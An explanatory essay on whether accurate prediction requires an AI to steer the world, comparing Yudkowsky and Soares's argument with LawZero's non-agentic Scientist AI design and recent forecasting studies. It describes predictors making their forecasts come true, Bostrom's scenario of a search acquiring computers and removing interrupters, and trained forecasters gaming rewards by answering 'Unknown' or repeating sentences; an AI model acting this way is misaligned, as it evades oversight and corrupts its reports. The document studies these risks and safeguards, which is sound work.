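# Can prediction require steering? Experiments, intermediate actions and the limits of non-agentic scientific models

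## Prediction, experiment and control: what the terms mean

Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether a system can predict the physical world well without also acting on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, think that in general it cannot. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that good predictions often depend on experiments, which require planning and action. LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a highly capable model that estimates probabilities and has no aims of its own. Both sides worry about AI agents, which pursue goals in the world and might do so against human interests. A pure predictor would avoid much of that danger, if such a system can exist and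 still predict well.

In everyday speech "predict", "experiment" and "control" shade into one another, and a good deal of the disagreement hides in the shading.

### Scoring a prediction

A prediction assigns probabilities to what one will observe, and a score computed after the observation measures its quality. The score must be chosen carefully because some scores reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 80 per cent likely that a greenhouse will pass 30 °C this afternoon, and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Honestly reporting 0.8 gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while reporting complete certainty gives 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares use the same numbers but give 0.64 for the honest report, which is the first product alone.)

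Taking logarithms fixes this. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and lower is better. If an event happens, the loss is 0.32 bits for a forecast of 0.8, 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5 and 6.6 bits for a forecast of 0.01. The loss is infinite for a forecast of 0. For the greenhouse forecaster, whose real belief is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.72 bits for saying 0.8, 0.79 bits for saying 0.9 and 1 bit for saying 0.5, so reporting the real belief gives the lowest expected loss.

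Under some other scoring rules, too, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. The logarithm has a further property, which Yudkowsky and Soares single out, that the total loss is the same whether two questions are scored separately or as one. Say the forecaster gives 0.8 to a hot afternoon and 0.75 to dry soil if the afternoon is hot. If both happen, the two losses are 0.32 and 0.42 bits. Their sum, 0.74, equals the loss on the single forecast "hot and dry", which has probability 0.6.

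Forecasters often can't achieve a loss of zero. Nobody can average less than 1 bit per toss on a fair coin, for example, so log loss is most useful for comparing forecasters who face the same events.

### Steering, and why good steerers need not agree

Steering is choosing actions so that the world ends up in one state rather than another. The chess program Stockfish steers in this sense because it chooses moves that lead to checkmate against almost any human opponent.

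Yudkowsky and Soares contrast prediction with steering. As two minds with the same information get better at prediction, their predictions tend to converge, because there is one world to check them against and roughly one good way to score them. Minds that are excellent at steering may still pursue opposite goals, as equally skilled generals on opposing sides of a war do.

Their formal version uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Very roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth to that thing. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given; Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together.) Observation can correct the beliefs, but the mathematics does not determine a correct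 utility function, so the goal remains a free parameter.

Much of steering is not arbitrary, however, as Yudkowsky and Soares grant. A driving instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where the pupil will want to go. The claim about predictors also depends on their having "the same information". If one forecaster has records of what happened when somebody interfered with a system and another has none, the two need not agree about what interference does. Experiments matter to the dispute because they change the information that a predictor starts from.

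### Watching, measuring, intervening, controlling

The greenhouse has a roof vent, a heater, a thermometer by the bench, and a gardener who opens the vent when it gets too warm and writes everything in a log. The forecaster wants to know the probability that the bench will be above 30 °C at 2 p.m.

At a minimum, the forecaster can watch, which here means reading the log. The log is observational data, a record of a system that nobody disturbed in order to learn about it. The gardener does act on the greenhouse, but to protect the plants, and opens the vent depending on how hot it is.

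The forecaster might instead choose what to measure. Hanging a second thermometer under the roof, or reading the first one at three in the morning, doesn't change the air temperature but does provide data that the log did not contain.

Intervening goes further than measuring because it sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. Suppose somebody tosses a coin every noon, then opens the vent on heads and shuts it on tails, whatever the thermometer reads. The record of what followed is interventional data, regardless of who tossed the coin or who later reads the record. An experiment is an intervention or a chosen measurement made in order to learn something, so the coin-controlled vent and the extra thermometer can both be experiments.

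Control over an outcome is much harder to achieve. It is the ability to bring a particular variable to a chosen value reliably, despite disturbances. In the greenhouse, that might mean holding the bench at 22 °C through a July noon, a passing cloud, a January frost and a door left open. Someone could toss the coin for a year and learn precisely what the vent does without gaining this ability, since opening the vent on a frosty night only makes the bench colder. Holding the temperature takes a strong enough heater and something to switch it on and off. A simple thermostat made from a strip of two metals can do the switching without forecasting anything.

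The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the standard notation for distinguishing observation from intervention. P(y given x) is the probability of y when x is observed, and P(y given do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x. Let x be "the vent is open" and y be "the bench is above 30 °C". In the log, P(y given x) is high because the gardener opens the vent on hot days. But opening the vent lets heat out, so P(y given do(x)) is lower than the probability of y when someone holds the vent shut. Confusing the two quantities could therefore lead someone reading the log to conclude, wrongly, that opening the vent heats the greenhouse.

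Both numbers are predictions, but they answer different questions. The first is the right one to report if the gardener will carry on as usual and the forecaster can see that the vent is open. The second is the right one when somebody asks what would happen if a visitor propped the vent open. Log loss applies to both, but we can directly score a forecast about do(x) only when somebody actually does x.

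### What makes a system an agent

LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree in *The Scientist AI*, their overview of the project. They break agency into three features and call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper that set out LawZero's approach, gives a person with locked-in syndrome as an example of zero affordances. But many such patients can answer questions by moving their eyes, so they still have an affordance, and an AI that only answers questions is in much the same position. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues count talking to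 human operators as an affordance, even for an AI sealed off from everything else.

Goal-directedness means preferring some states of the world to others and favouring behaviour that brings them about. A chess engine has it. A classifier trained on plain log loss does not, according to both LawZero texts, but one trained to count a particular class double does have a preference. Suppose, for example, that frost follows on 20 per cent of nights that look like tonight. Plain log loss is lowest, on average, for a forecast of 0.2. If the trainer doubles the penalty on frosty nights, the forecast with the lowest average loss becomes (2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or one third. The forecast then reflects someone's priorities as well as the weather. This preference is weak, since the classifier cannot cause a frost, but LawZero still counts it as one because a neutral predictor's probabilities should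 depend only on the evidence.

Intelligence, the last of the three, is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, through learning, memory and reasoning. The greenhouse thermostat can switch a heater and has a set temperature, but it has almost no intelligence. By contrast, LawZero's planned system would have as much intelligence as possible, narrow affordances and, if the design works, no goals.

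A non-agentic predictor is a model that outputs probabilities and neither acts nor selects its outputs for their effects. The definition rules out selecting outputs for their effects because log loss compares a forecast with what happened, regardless of why it happened. A forecaster who announces 31 °C and then shuts the vent will score very well. So may one who never touches the vent but has noticed how the gardener reacts to forecasts, and chooses a forecast that this reaction will make true.

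Agency can also come from what surrounds a model. A scaffold is ordinary code that determines what a model is asked and how its answers are used. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask their predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. The predictor and scaffold together would then be an agent, even if the predictor alone was not.

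### Three claims in one sentence

With these terms in hand, "prediction requires steering" turns out to be ambiguous between claims of very different strength:

- (a) Somebody must have intervened for the needed data to exist.
- (b) The predictor itself must choose or run the interventions.
- (c) The predictor must be able to bring about the outcomes it predicts.

Claim (a) is compatible with a predictor that never acts. Predicting what would happen if a vent were propped open may well require that somebody has moved the vent regardless of the heat, but the forecaster can use that person's records.

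Claim (b) makes the predictor responsible for intermediate actions, which are actions taken to improve a prediction before making it, such as building apparatus, measuring or calling a software tool. The predictor could still choose an action without carrying it out. For example, a forecaster could write "leave the vent shut on the next three sunny days" on a slip of paper, and the gardener could decide whether to follow the instruction.

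Claim (c), that prediction requires control, is false as a general statement. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second and have no influence over the Moon. But a system good enough at (b) might in practice also acquire a good deal of (c). Whether it would is still an open question, and the meaning of "predict" can't answer it because it depends on how the abilities are related.

People in this debate often slide from one claim to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares first observe that predicting the physical world sometimes takes new theories and that new theories often take experiments, which is close to (a). They then move to (b) by describing what "you" must do to run those experiments, which treats the predictor and the experimenter as the same person. Since they count any planning as steering, even choosing what to think about next, they can fairly say that such a predictor steers. Showing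 that it can also push large parts of the world where it likes would take a further argument. Their opponents can also confuse the claims, since someone who points to eclipses has refuted (c) but not (a) or (b).

### How the dispute arose

The argument predates the AI systems it now concerns. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) held that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, partly to plan how it acquires knowledge. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the opposite view in a published exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). They discussed a "Google Maps AGI", a generally intelligent machine that takes its data as fixed, works out the likely result of each possible action, and reports back. Tallinn objected that wrapping a trivial program around it would produce a powerful optimiser. Karnofsky's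 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) brought the name "tool" AI to a wide audience. It also addressed the worry that gathering data is itself something agents do, answering that a tool could print out what further data it would need and why, and leave the gathering to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated question-answering machines as "oracles" and, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, allowed that an oracle might be either a mere tool or an agent confined to giving answers. The essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replied to Karnofsky that agents would beat tools at learning as well as at acting because they can pick their own data, which is an argument about (b). Bengio and his colleagues proposed the Scientist AI in February 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed in September, and its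 online supplement repeats the 2008 objection, using the example of a physicist's half-built apparatus that needs stronger magnets.

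## The case that accurate prediction requires steering

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case against pure predictors in a short passage of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that to predict an unfamiliar part of the physical world very well, someone may first have to discover the equations that govern it. That often takes experiments, which have to be planned, and the plans often change along the way. For example, a physicist who finds that a half-built apparatus needs stronger magnets must rethink the rest of the plan.

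They add that thinking is a kind of steering. To predict well, a mind has to decide which thoughts to have and in what order, and choose a suitable mental tool for each task. People mostly do this without noticing, but Yudkowsky and Soares still count it as strategy. On this view, even a predictor with a fixed set of data and no way to act on the outside world would have to steer.

Both points matter to Yudkowsky and Soares because a real AI doesn't have to keep prediction and steering in separate parts. If a predictor has to learn to steer in order to predict, more training will keep improving its accuracy, but no comparable process moves its steering toward goals people would endorse.

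Scoring a system on accuracy does discipline its steering, because a system that plans its experiments badly will predict badly. But we can't tell from the score whether a system has no aims beyond the next answer or predicts well because accurate predictions happen to serve some other aim. Even a simple preference for accuracy would be risky in a powerful system, which could satisfy it by making the world easier to predict. Gwern lists this among the known problems with question-answering machines.

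### Who has to order the magnets

The argument is that prediction sometimes needs new theory, which often needs experiments. This establishes claim (a), that somebody must have intervened for the needed data to exist, for a large class of questions. It doesn't yet establish claim (b), that the predictor must choose or run the interventions.

An engineer could build the apparatus while a model only estimates probabilities. Suppose the engineer asks how likely the particle beam is to reach the detector, and the model estimates 4 per cent with the present magnets and 85 per cent with magnets twice as strong. The engineer then orders the stronger magnets. The plan changes midway, as in the original example, but the engineer makes the change instead of the model.

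Getting from (a) to (b) requires the further premise that dividing the work like this loses a lot of accuracy. One possible source of loss is delay, since people take time to approve each step. Another is that the engineer had to think of stronger magnets before asking about them. In unfamiliar physics, figuring out what to try may be most of the work, and a model that only answers questions leaves much of it to the people asking.

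They could give that job to a program that proposes designs and submits each one to the model for a forecast. The program and the model together would then do the planning, as in Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky. But this arrangement also shows that the planning can sit outside the model, where people can inspect it or switch it off. The magnets example therefore makes it plausible that something in the laboratory must steer, but it doesn't establish whether that has to be the model.

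### Gwern's levels of action

Gwern gives a more systematic reason to expect a loss. He argues that an agent can pick its own data and also apply its skill at choosing actions to its own workings. He describes five levels at which an agent can make such choices.

- Within a computation, a neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on (the mechanism called attention), when to consult an external memory, and how long to keep computing. Engineers have to charge it for time, because a network that cares only about error will spend as long as it can on every problem.
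- In training, an algorithm can choose which examples to learn from next and how large a correction to make after each mistake.
- In data selection, a system can ask for the examples that would teach it most. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat needs more cats, and choosing well can cut the number of examples it needs.
- In model design, a search program can set the number of layers and the many other options that engineers would otherwise pick by hand.
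- In the outside world, a system can run experiments and adapt them as results come in.

Gwern grants that systems with this flexibility are harder to build, can take much more computation to train, and use some of their data to learn how to choose. He still expects them to perform better overall than systems without it, by a margin that probably grows as computers become more powerful and datasets larger.

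Most of these levels are far from steering the world, and only at the last one does a system act on what it is trying to predict. Nearly every modern language model uses attention, including those trained only to predict fixed text, and nobody would call a weather model an agent because it gives some pressure readings more weight than others. If choosing in this sense makes a system an agent, then the tools in Gwern's comparison are already agents, and calling a system an agent is no longer a reason for alarm.

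Gwern's main example for that level is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then played against itself, which took it from professional strength to beyond any human. The example is weaker than it looks because, as Gwern acknowledges, the aim also changed, from predicting human moves to winning, and a program that outplays people isn't necessarily better at predicting what they will do. The self-play also took place inside software that already contained the rules of Go, so AlphaGo had no unknown physics to discover.

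Gwern's point about gaps in the record is stronger. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of what they do contain few examples of what those mistakes lead to. A Go model trained only on human games can play badly against strategies so poor that no person would have tried them, because it has never seen the resulting positions. A system that explores for itself will have encountered them. A predictor of the physical world could have the same blind spots if its data came entirely from competent people running their equipment normally. The remedy is data from outside normal use, which the system could get by exploring or from somebody else's exploration, so the argument returns to claim (a).

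### The proof that agents can match tools

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action other than reporting its answers, and it can do better than the tool when other actions would help.

In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to a tool and A the set open to an agent. Every strategy in T is also in A. Write L(T) and L(A) for the lowest expected log loss that any strategy in each set achieves. The minimum over a larger set can't be higher than the minimum over a smaller set that it contains, so

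L(A) ≤ L(T).

This is correct, but it compares the best strategy in each set, and training may not find the best one. Gwern addresses this by requiring that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration where action is useful. He also concedes that a reader could accept the proof and still think that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

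Suppose the best possible tool would lose 0.50 bits per question and the best possible agent 0.45. Training leaves the tool 0.02 bits short of its best and the agent, which has more to learn, 0.10 short. The tool then loses 0.52 bits per question and the agent 0.55, so the tool predicts better even though the inequality holds for the best possible versions. With much more data, both shortfalls would shrink and the order might reverse. Experiments are needed to tell which case applies to a given problem and how large the gap is, since "at least as good" allows a gap of zero.

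Under the inequality, an agent can also score better by changing the outcome, which should not count as better prediction. For example, it could beat the 1-bit limit on a fair coin by swapping the coin for one with two heads. Part of any agent's advantage in the score could therefore come from such changes rather than from knowing more. To compare knowledge, one would have to forbid the agent to touch whatever it must predict, while allowing it to experiment on other things of the same kind.

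The proof also does not settle which part of a system must act. In a laboratory where people run every experiment and a tool makes every forecast, the laboratory can choose to only consult the tool, so by the same reasoning it can always do at least as well as the tool alone. The proof therefore supports having an actor somewhere in the system, but gives no reason to put that actor inside the model.

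### Do forecasters gain from directing their own thoughts?

The claim about thoughts is harder to rebut, because a reasoning model makes those choices itself. Since 2025 several groups have trained language models to reason before they forecast, using reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model writes several chains of reasoning about the same question, each ending in a probability. The trainers score each probability against the known outcome, but they don't tell the model how to reason.

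These groups mostly report the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 machine-written ones. The model saw each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model scored 0.215 (lower is better), and the average of seven answers from the trained model scored 0.190. Averaging alone helps a little, but single answers from a version trained only on the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199. OpenAI's much larger reasoning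 model o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Future-as-Label*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions, and its Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Its log loss fell from 1.04 bits to 0.83, so by that measure the untrained model had done slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 1 bit. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239, and an untrained model seven times the size reached 0.211.

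In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions with no fixed list of answers, such as who will become a country's prime minister, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, all later than the training material, the model had a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

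So models that learn to reason toward a forecast get better at forecasting. But this supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim only if the improvement comes from better-directed thoughts, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Some of the evidence is favourable. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) compares a model's reasoning before and after such training. The untrained model tended to summarise recent events. The trained one usually started from base rates and set up a simple statistical model, without being prompted to. The measured rate of statistical modelling rose from 0.25 to 0.96. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) describes a more direct test, on a model trained to forecast electricity and wind measurements. Removing its reasoning raised the squared error by 3 to 7 per cent, shuffling the reasoning by 11 to 17 per cent, and corrupting it by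 14 to 22 per cent. The forecasts plainly depended on the reasoning, though bad reasoning hurt them much more than good reasoning helped.

Other results suggest that much of the improvement happens before any reasoning starts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained forecaster made to answer immediately gave mostly the same answer and confidence as it would have after reasoning. Reasoning still improved accuracy, but only slightly. Letting the model commit to an answer early when its immediate answers agreed with one another cut the generated text by 30 to 47 per cent without reducing accuracy.

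*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compares a model trained to answer directly with the same model trained to reason first. The task was to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The model that answered directly scored 77.1 per cent, while the models trained by reinforcement learning to reason scored between 69 and 73 per cent. On two test sets from outside the training domain, however, the best reasoning model led by 3 to 4 points. This lead probably owes more to the training method than to the thoughts the model chose, because its reasoning had deteriorated during training into superficial remarks, such as preferring an idea for being "more recent"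 when neither idea carried a date.

These are small models by current standards, and news questions often depend on base rates, which a model can absorb without learning to derive anything. Predicting the behaviour of a new material from first principles would presumably depend far more on a long, well-ordered chain of reasoning. The forecasting studies therefore show that directing one's thoughts helps somewhat with news questions, but they provide little evidence about the kind of question Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind.

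*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a theoretical result for an agent that can either act or think at each step. Thinking changes only the agent's internal state and earns no reward, but it uses up a step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of later rewards by a factor γ below 1. The value of a policy that thinks k times before acting is therefore γ^k times what it would get by taking the same action immediately, so an optimal policy never thinks.

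Thinking does help an agent with an imperfect policy if it switches the agent to a better behaviour already in its repertoire. With γ at 0.9, a thought is worthwhile only if the behaviour it leads to is over 11 per cent more valuable. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent has to walk along a corridor to a goal. Early in learning it thought before walking, but after ten rounds of improvement it just walked. On this account, steering thought makes up for what a predictor can't yet do immediately, and isn't part of prediction as such. But any real predictor will face questions it can't answer immediately, so this is only modest reassurance for people who build predictors.

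### Whether steering thoughts means steering the world

A model that decides to consider base rates first changes only its own working memory, so choosing its own computations is not in itself the steering that worries people. In Turtel and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the model output a single number to its environment, about events that were already over when training began. Its reasoning could not affect those events, so training could not reward it for affecting them.

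Planning how to search for an answer may still lead a system to steer the world. Gwern quotes a warning from Bostrom that software that searches for solutions in sophisticated ways might plan its own search, and that the best plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anybody who could interrupt. This would require a search that includes actions in the world as well as thoughts, and a system that can carry out the plan. A predictor that divides a fixed amount of computation among lines of reasoning meets neither condition, but one that can rent computers and run code could meet both.

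The forecasting studies also contain small, harmless examples of training that produced behaviour nobody intended. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model with a version of the Brier score alone, it learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40 per cent of questions, because a hesitant guess earned so little even when it was right. Adding a separate reward for correct answers cut this to about 4 per cent. One of the models in Mule and colleagues' study stopped reasoning but still received the reward for correct formatting. When its trainers penalised short answers, it made its answers longer by repeating three or four sentences. These models were only finding easy ways to score, but they illustrate that a score for accuracy doesn't fully determine what a system learns to do to get it.

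Looking things up falls between pure thought and experiment. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to search a news archive, read articles, run calculations and report probabilities. They split its shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the difference in expected score between the best forecast anyone could make from the whole archive and the best forecast from the articles the model found. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the one the model gave.

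Training improved the model's Brier score on 230 events from 0.731 to 0.626, and its accuracy from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent. The Brier score here runs higher because it adds up the errors on every possible answer, and these questions can have many. Spreading the probability evenly gives 0.771. To find where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues ran swaps that tested evidence collection and evidence reading separately, and found that training had improved both.

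This is the best evidence in the group for a mild form of claim (b). A model that learned to choose what to look at found better evidence, which led to better forecasts. The form is mild because searching an archive doesn't change it. The swaps also show that one system can gather the evidence while another turns it into probabilities. And much of the benefit doesn't require the forecaster to choose anything, since Chandak and colleagues raised accuracy by 9 to 18 per cent across a range of models by having a fixed search procedure supply the five most relevant passages.

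### Prediction in brains

Some neuroscientists argue from biology that prediction seems to have evolved from the control of action. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a recent account of this view. Bacteria such as *E. coli* were sensing chemicals and moving toward the useful ones long before nervous systems existed. Evolution then added new layers of control on top of older ones. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem steady posture and breathing, and slower circuits above them choose between courses of action. Because signals arrive late and outside forces disturb the body, an animal does better if it can anticipate what its movements will do. Rival theories of the brain disagree about the mechanism, but according to the paper they agree that neural predictions survive only insofar as they improve the regulation of action.

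Even if the only general-purpose predictors known to biology are controllers, that is weak evidence that general prediction needs control. Natural selection would not have favored an animal that predicted well and did nothing, so we would expect to find no such animals whether or not they are possible. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* itself disclaims the conclusion that artificial systems must resemble brains, since much in the brain reflects metabolism and ancestry and may have nothing to do with what intelligence requires. Language models also developed in the opposite order, learning to predict text before engineers added tools and the means of acting.

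However, the text they learned from came from people who had been acting on the world. Manuals, laboratory reports and computer code record what worked after somebody had tried several things that didn't. A language model learns from the results of that control without having exercised any, which fits claim (a) much better than (b). The paper notes a drawback of learning this way: a model trained on such records can produce a fluent description of a course of action but still be poor at judging whether it is feasible with particular equipment, or how to recover when it fails. The paper leaves open whether human records are enough for robust, general-purpose agency, or whether a system has to act and observe the consequences itself.

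## The case for a predictor that does not act

LawZero wants to build a system that learns from human records and leaves all acting to others. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to an idealised theoretical scientist, who has absorbed the laws of nature and works out what would happen in different circumstances without caring which outcome occurs. They cite the laws themselves as evidence that prediction without preference is possible, since gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, compares the system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

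Theoretical scientists depend on experiments, but other people can run them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal design with this division of labour. A Predictor estimates probabilities, an Explainer suggests hypotheses for it to consider, and a scaffold does everything else.

### Learning from records without imitating them

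An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it picks up writers' aims and mistakes along with their facts. LawZero would therefore rewrite the training data first, a step it calls contextualisation. It would present direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as claims, with their source and date. A flat-Earth website's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become the statement that the website made this claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false.

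The model still has to estimate whether the claim itself is true. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if flat-Earth pages flooded the internet, the model would learn more about the people who write them but would not necessarily consider a flat Earth more likely.

Learning starts from a prior, P₀, over causal models of the world, which are programs specifying how each variable depends on others. Shorter programs get more weight. Updating the prior on a dataset of n records, Dₙ, gives the posterior:

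Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

LawZero would train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the probability of a statement y, given some context x and all the records, because nobody could compute this probability exactly for every statement in natural language. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a sample input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

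Given the prior and the records, each question has one correct answer, so a perfectly trained Predictor cannot choose answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor's answers honest, but they can still be wrong about the world if the records are sparse or the prior is bad.

### One component proposes and another judges

The network's immediate answer may be poor on unfamiliar questions. The Explainer, a generative model, improves it by generating statements that might be relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and what would follow from it, and the system averages the results.

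For example, suppose the question is whether the greenhouse bench will pass 30 °C tomorrow, and the Explainer suggests that the vent motor has failed. The Predictor assigns a probability of 0.3 to that failure. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bench passing 30 °C if the motor has failed, and 0.2 if it hasn't. The forecast, averaged over both cases, is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

This arrangement answers Yudkowsky and Soares's point that good prediction takes well-directed thought. The Explainer directs thought but does not set the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two components the generator and the estimator, argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because a misleading suggestion does little harm if a neutral estimator evaluates it. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a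 powerful prover that need not be trusted.

The comparison works less well for probabilities than for proofs. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, averaging over any consideration the Explainer suggested would return the same forecast, so the Explainer could neither distort nor improve it. The Explainer helps only where the Predictor's answers are inconsistent, and in those cases a one-sided choice of considerations could tilt the forecast.

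### The scaffold

People write the scaffold's rules in advance and can audit them. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm with and without the release. If release would raise that probability too much, the scaffold withholds the answer.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to a designated harm, so the user does not receive it.

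The scaffold also has to make some choices that the posterior doesn't determine. For instance, several different forecasts might each come true if released, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that LawZero's design leaves the choice among them to the scaffold.

### Consequence invariance

If training rewarded a model whenever its released forecasts came true, it would also reward the model for making them come true, as the greenhouse forecaster did by shutting the vent. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil.

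LawZero's remedy is consequence invariance, a training rule under which the effects of a model's predictions on the world never influence how the model is trained. Trainers score the Predictor only against a fixed set of records. They may not reward it for what happens after it releases a forecast, or choose among saved versions of the network by how well their forecasts turned out in use. The Predictor can still learn to estimate what a forecast would cause. Once people have observed a forecast's consequences, they may add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a later training run.

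The rule would make it harder for LawZero to choose among versions, because it excludes the most natural test of a forecaster's skill, its record in use. It may also be hard to keep over several generations of models. An organisation that abandons a design because its released forecasts did badly has selected on consequences, even if it never did so in training.

Bengio and colleagues also give the rule a mathematical form, which they illustrate with a position on a number line. The position starts at 0 and moves one step up or down at a time. The Predictor outputs a probability of a step up, and if that output is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Every output in that range is therefore correct. Suppose one Predictor outputs 3/4 whenever the position is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. It will move the position to around 10 and keep it there, and its forecasts will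 be as well calibrated as any other Predictor's.

An accuracy score can't detect this, but a symmetry check can. Nothing in the prior or the records distinguishes up from down, so an invariant Predictor must treat them as mirror images. If it assigns probability 3/4 to a step up at +5, it must assign 3/4 to a step down at −5. The Predictor that steers toward 10 assigns 3/4 to a step up at both positions, so it is not invariant.

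Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor steering toward 0 would meet the symmetry requirement, since 0 is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse. A half-trained network will also break symmetries by accident, so they apply the requirement to the training process, which must not favour one Predictor over its mirror image.

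### Two theories that fit the data equally well

This kind of training gives the system no incentive to gather more information. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of two theories, A and B, that are equally consistent with all past observations. A human scientist might look for an experiment to decide between them, but the Scientist AI would average over both without seeking more evidence.

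Suppose theory A gives an event a probability of 0.9, theory B gives it 0.1, and the two are equally likely given the records. The posterior forecast is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which has a log loss of 1 bit whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who knew which theory was right would forecast 0.9 or 0.1 and have an average loss of 0.47 bits. Not knowing which theory is right therefore adds 0.53 bits to the average loss.

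The expected loss in bits for a forecast p is −½ log₂ p − ½ log₂ (1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.5, so a more confident forecast from the same records would have a higher expected loss.

| Forecast | Average loss if A is right | Average loss if B is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 3.00 | 1.74 |

Anyone who says a perfect Predictor would be less accurate because it doesn't experiment can only mean that it would be less accurate than a system with more data.

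The Predictor need not gather the extra data itself. Suppose the event can recur, and somebody sees it happen once. The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the forecast for the next occasion becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Whether or not the event happens, one such observation cuts the expected loss on the next forecast from 1 bit to 0.68. The Predictor can make this update as soon as somebody includes the observation in a question.

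For some decisions the missing 0.53 bits hardly matter. Suppose the event is a serious harm and the scaffold blocks any action with a risk above 20 per cent. A forecast of 0.5 then blocks the action, which is correct if A is right. If B is right, the risk was only 10 per cent and the action should have been allowed. Many such mistaken refusals are tolerable in a guardrail, but a forecast of 0.5 is of little use to a research laboratory trying to find out which theory is true.

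Fornasiere and colleagues add that users have no way to give the system a drive to experiment. That may be true of the estimator, but users can easily get its help with experiments. A user who asks for the probability of the event under A and then under B will get 0.9 and 0.1, and will know what to test. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed using the model to choose experiments by how much information each is expected to give about the competing theories.

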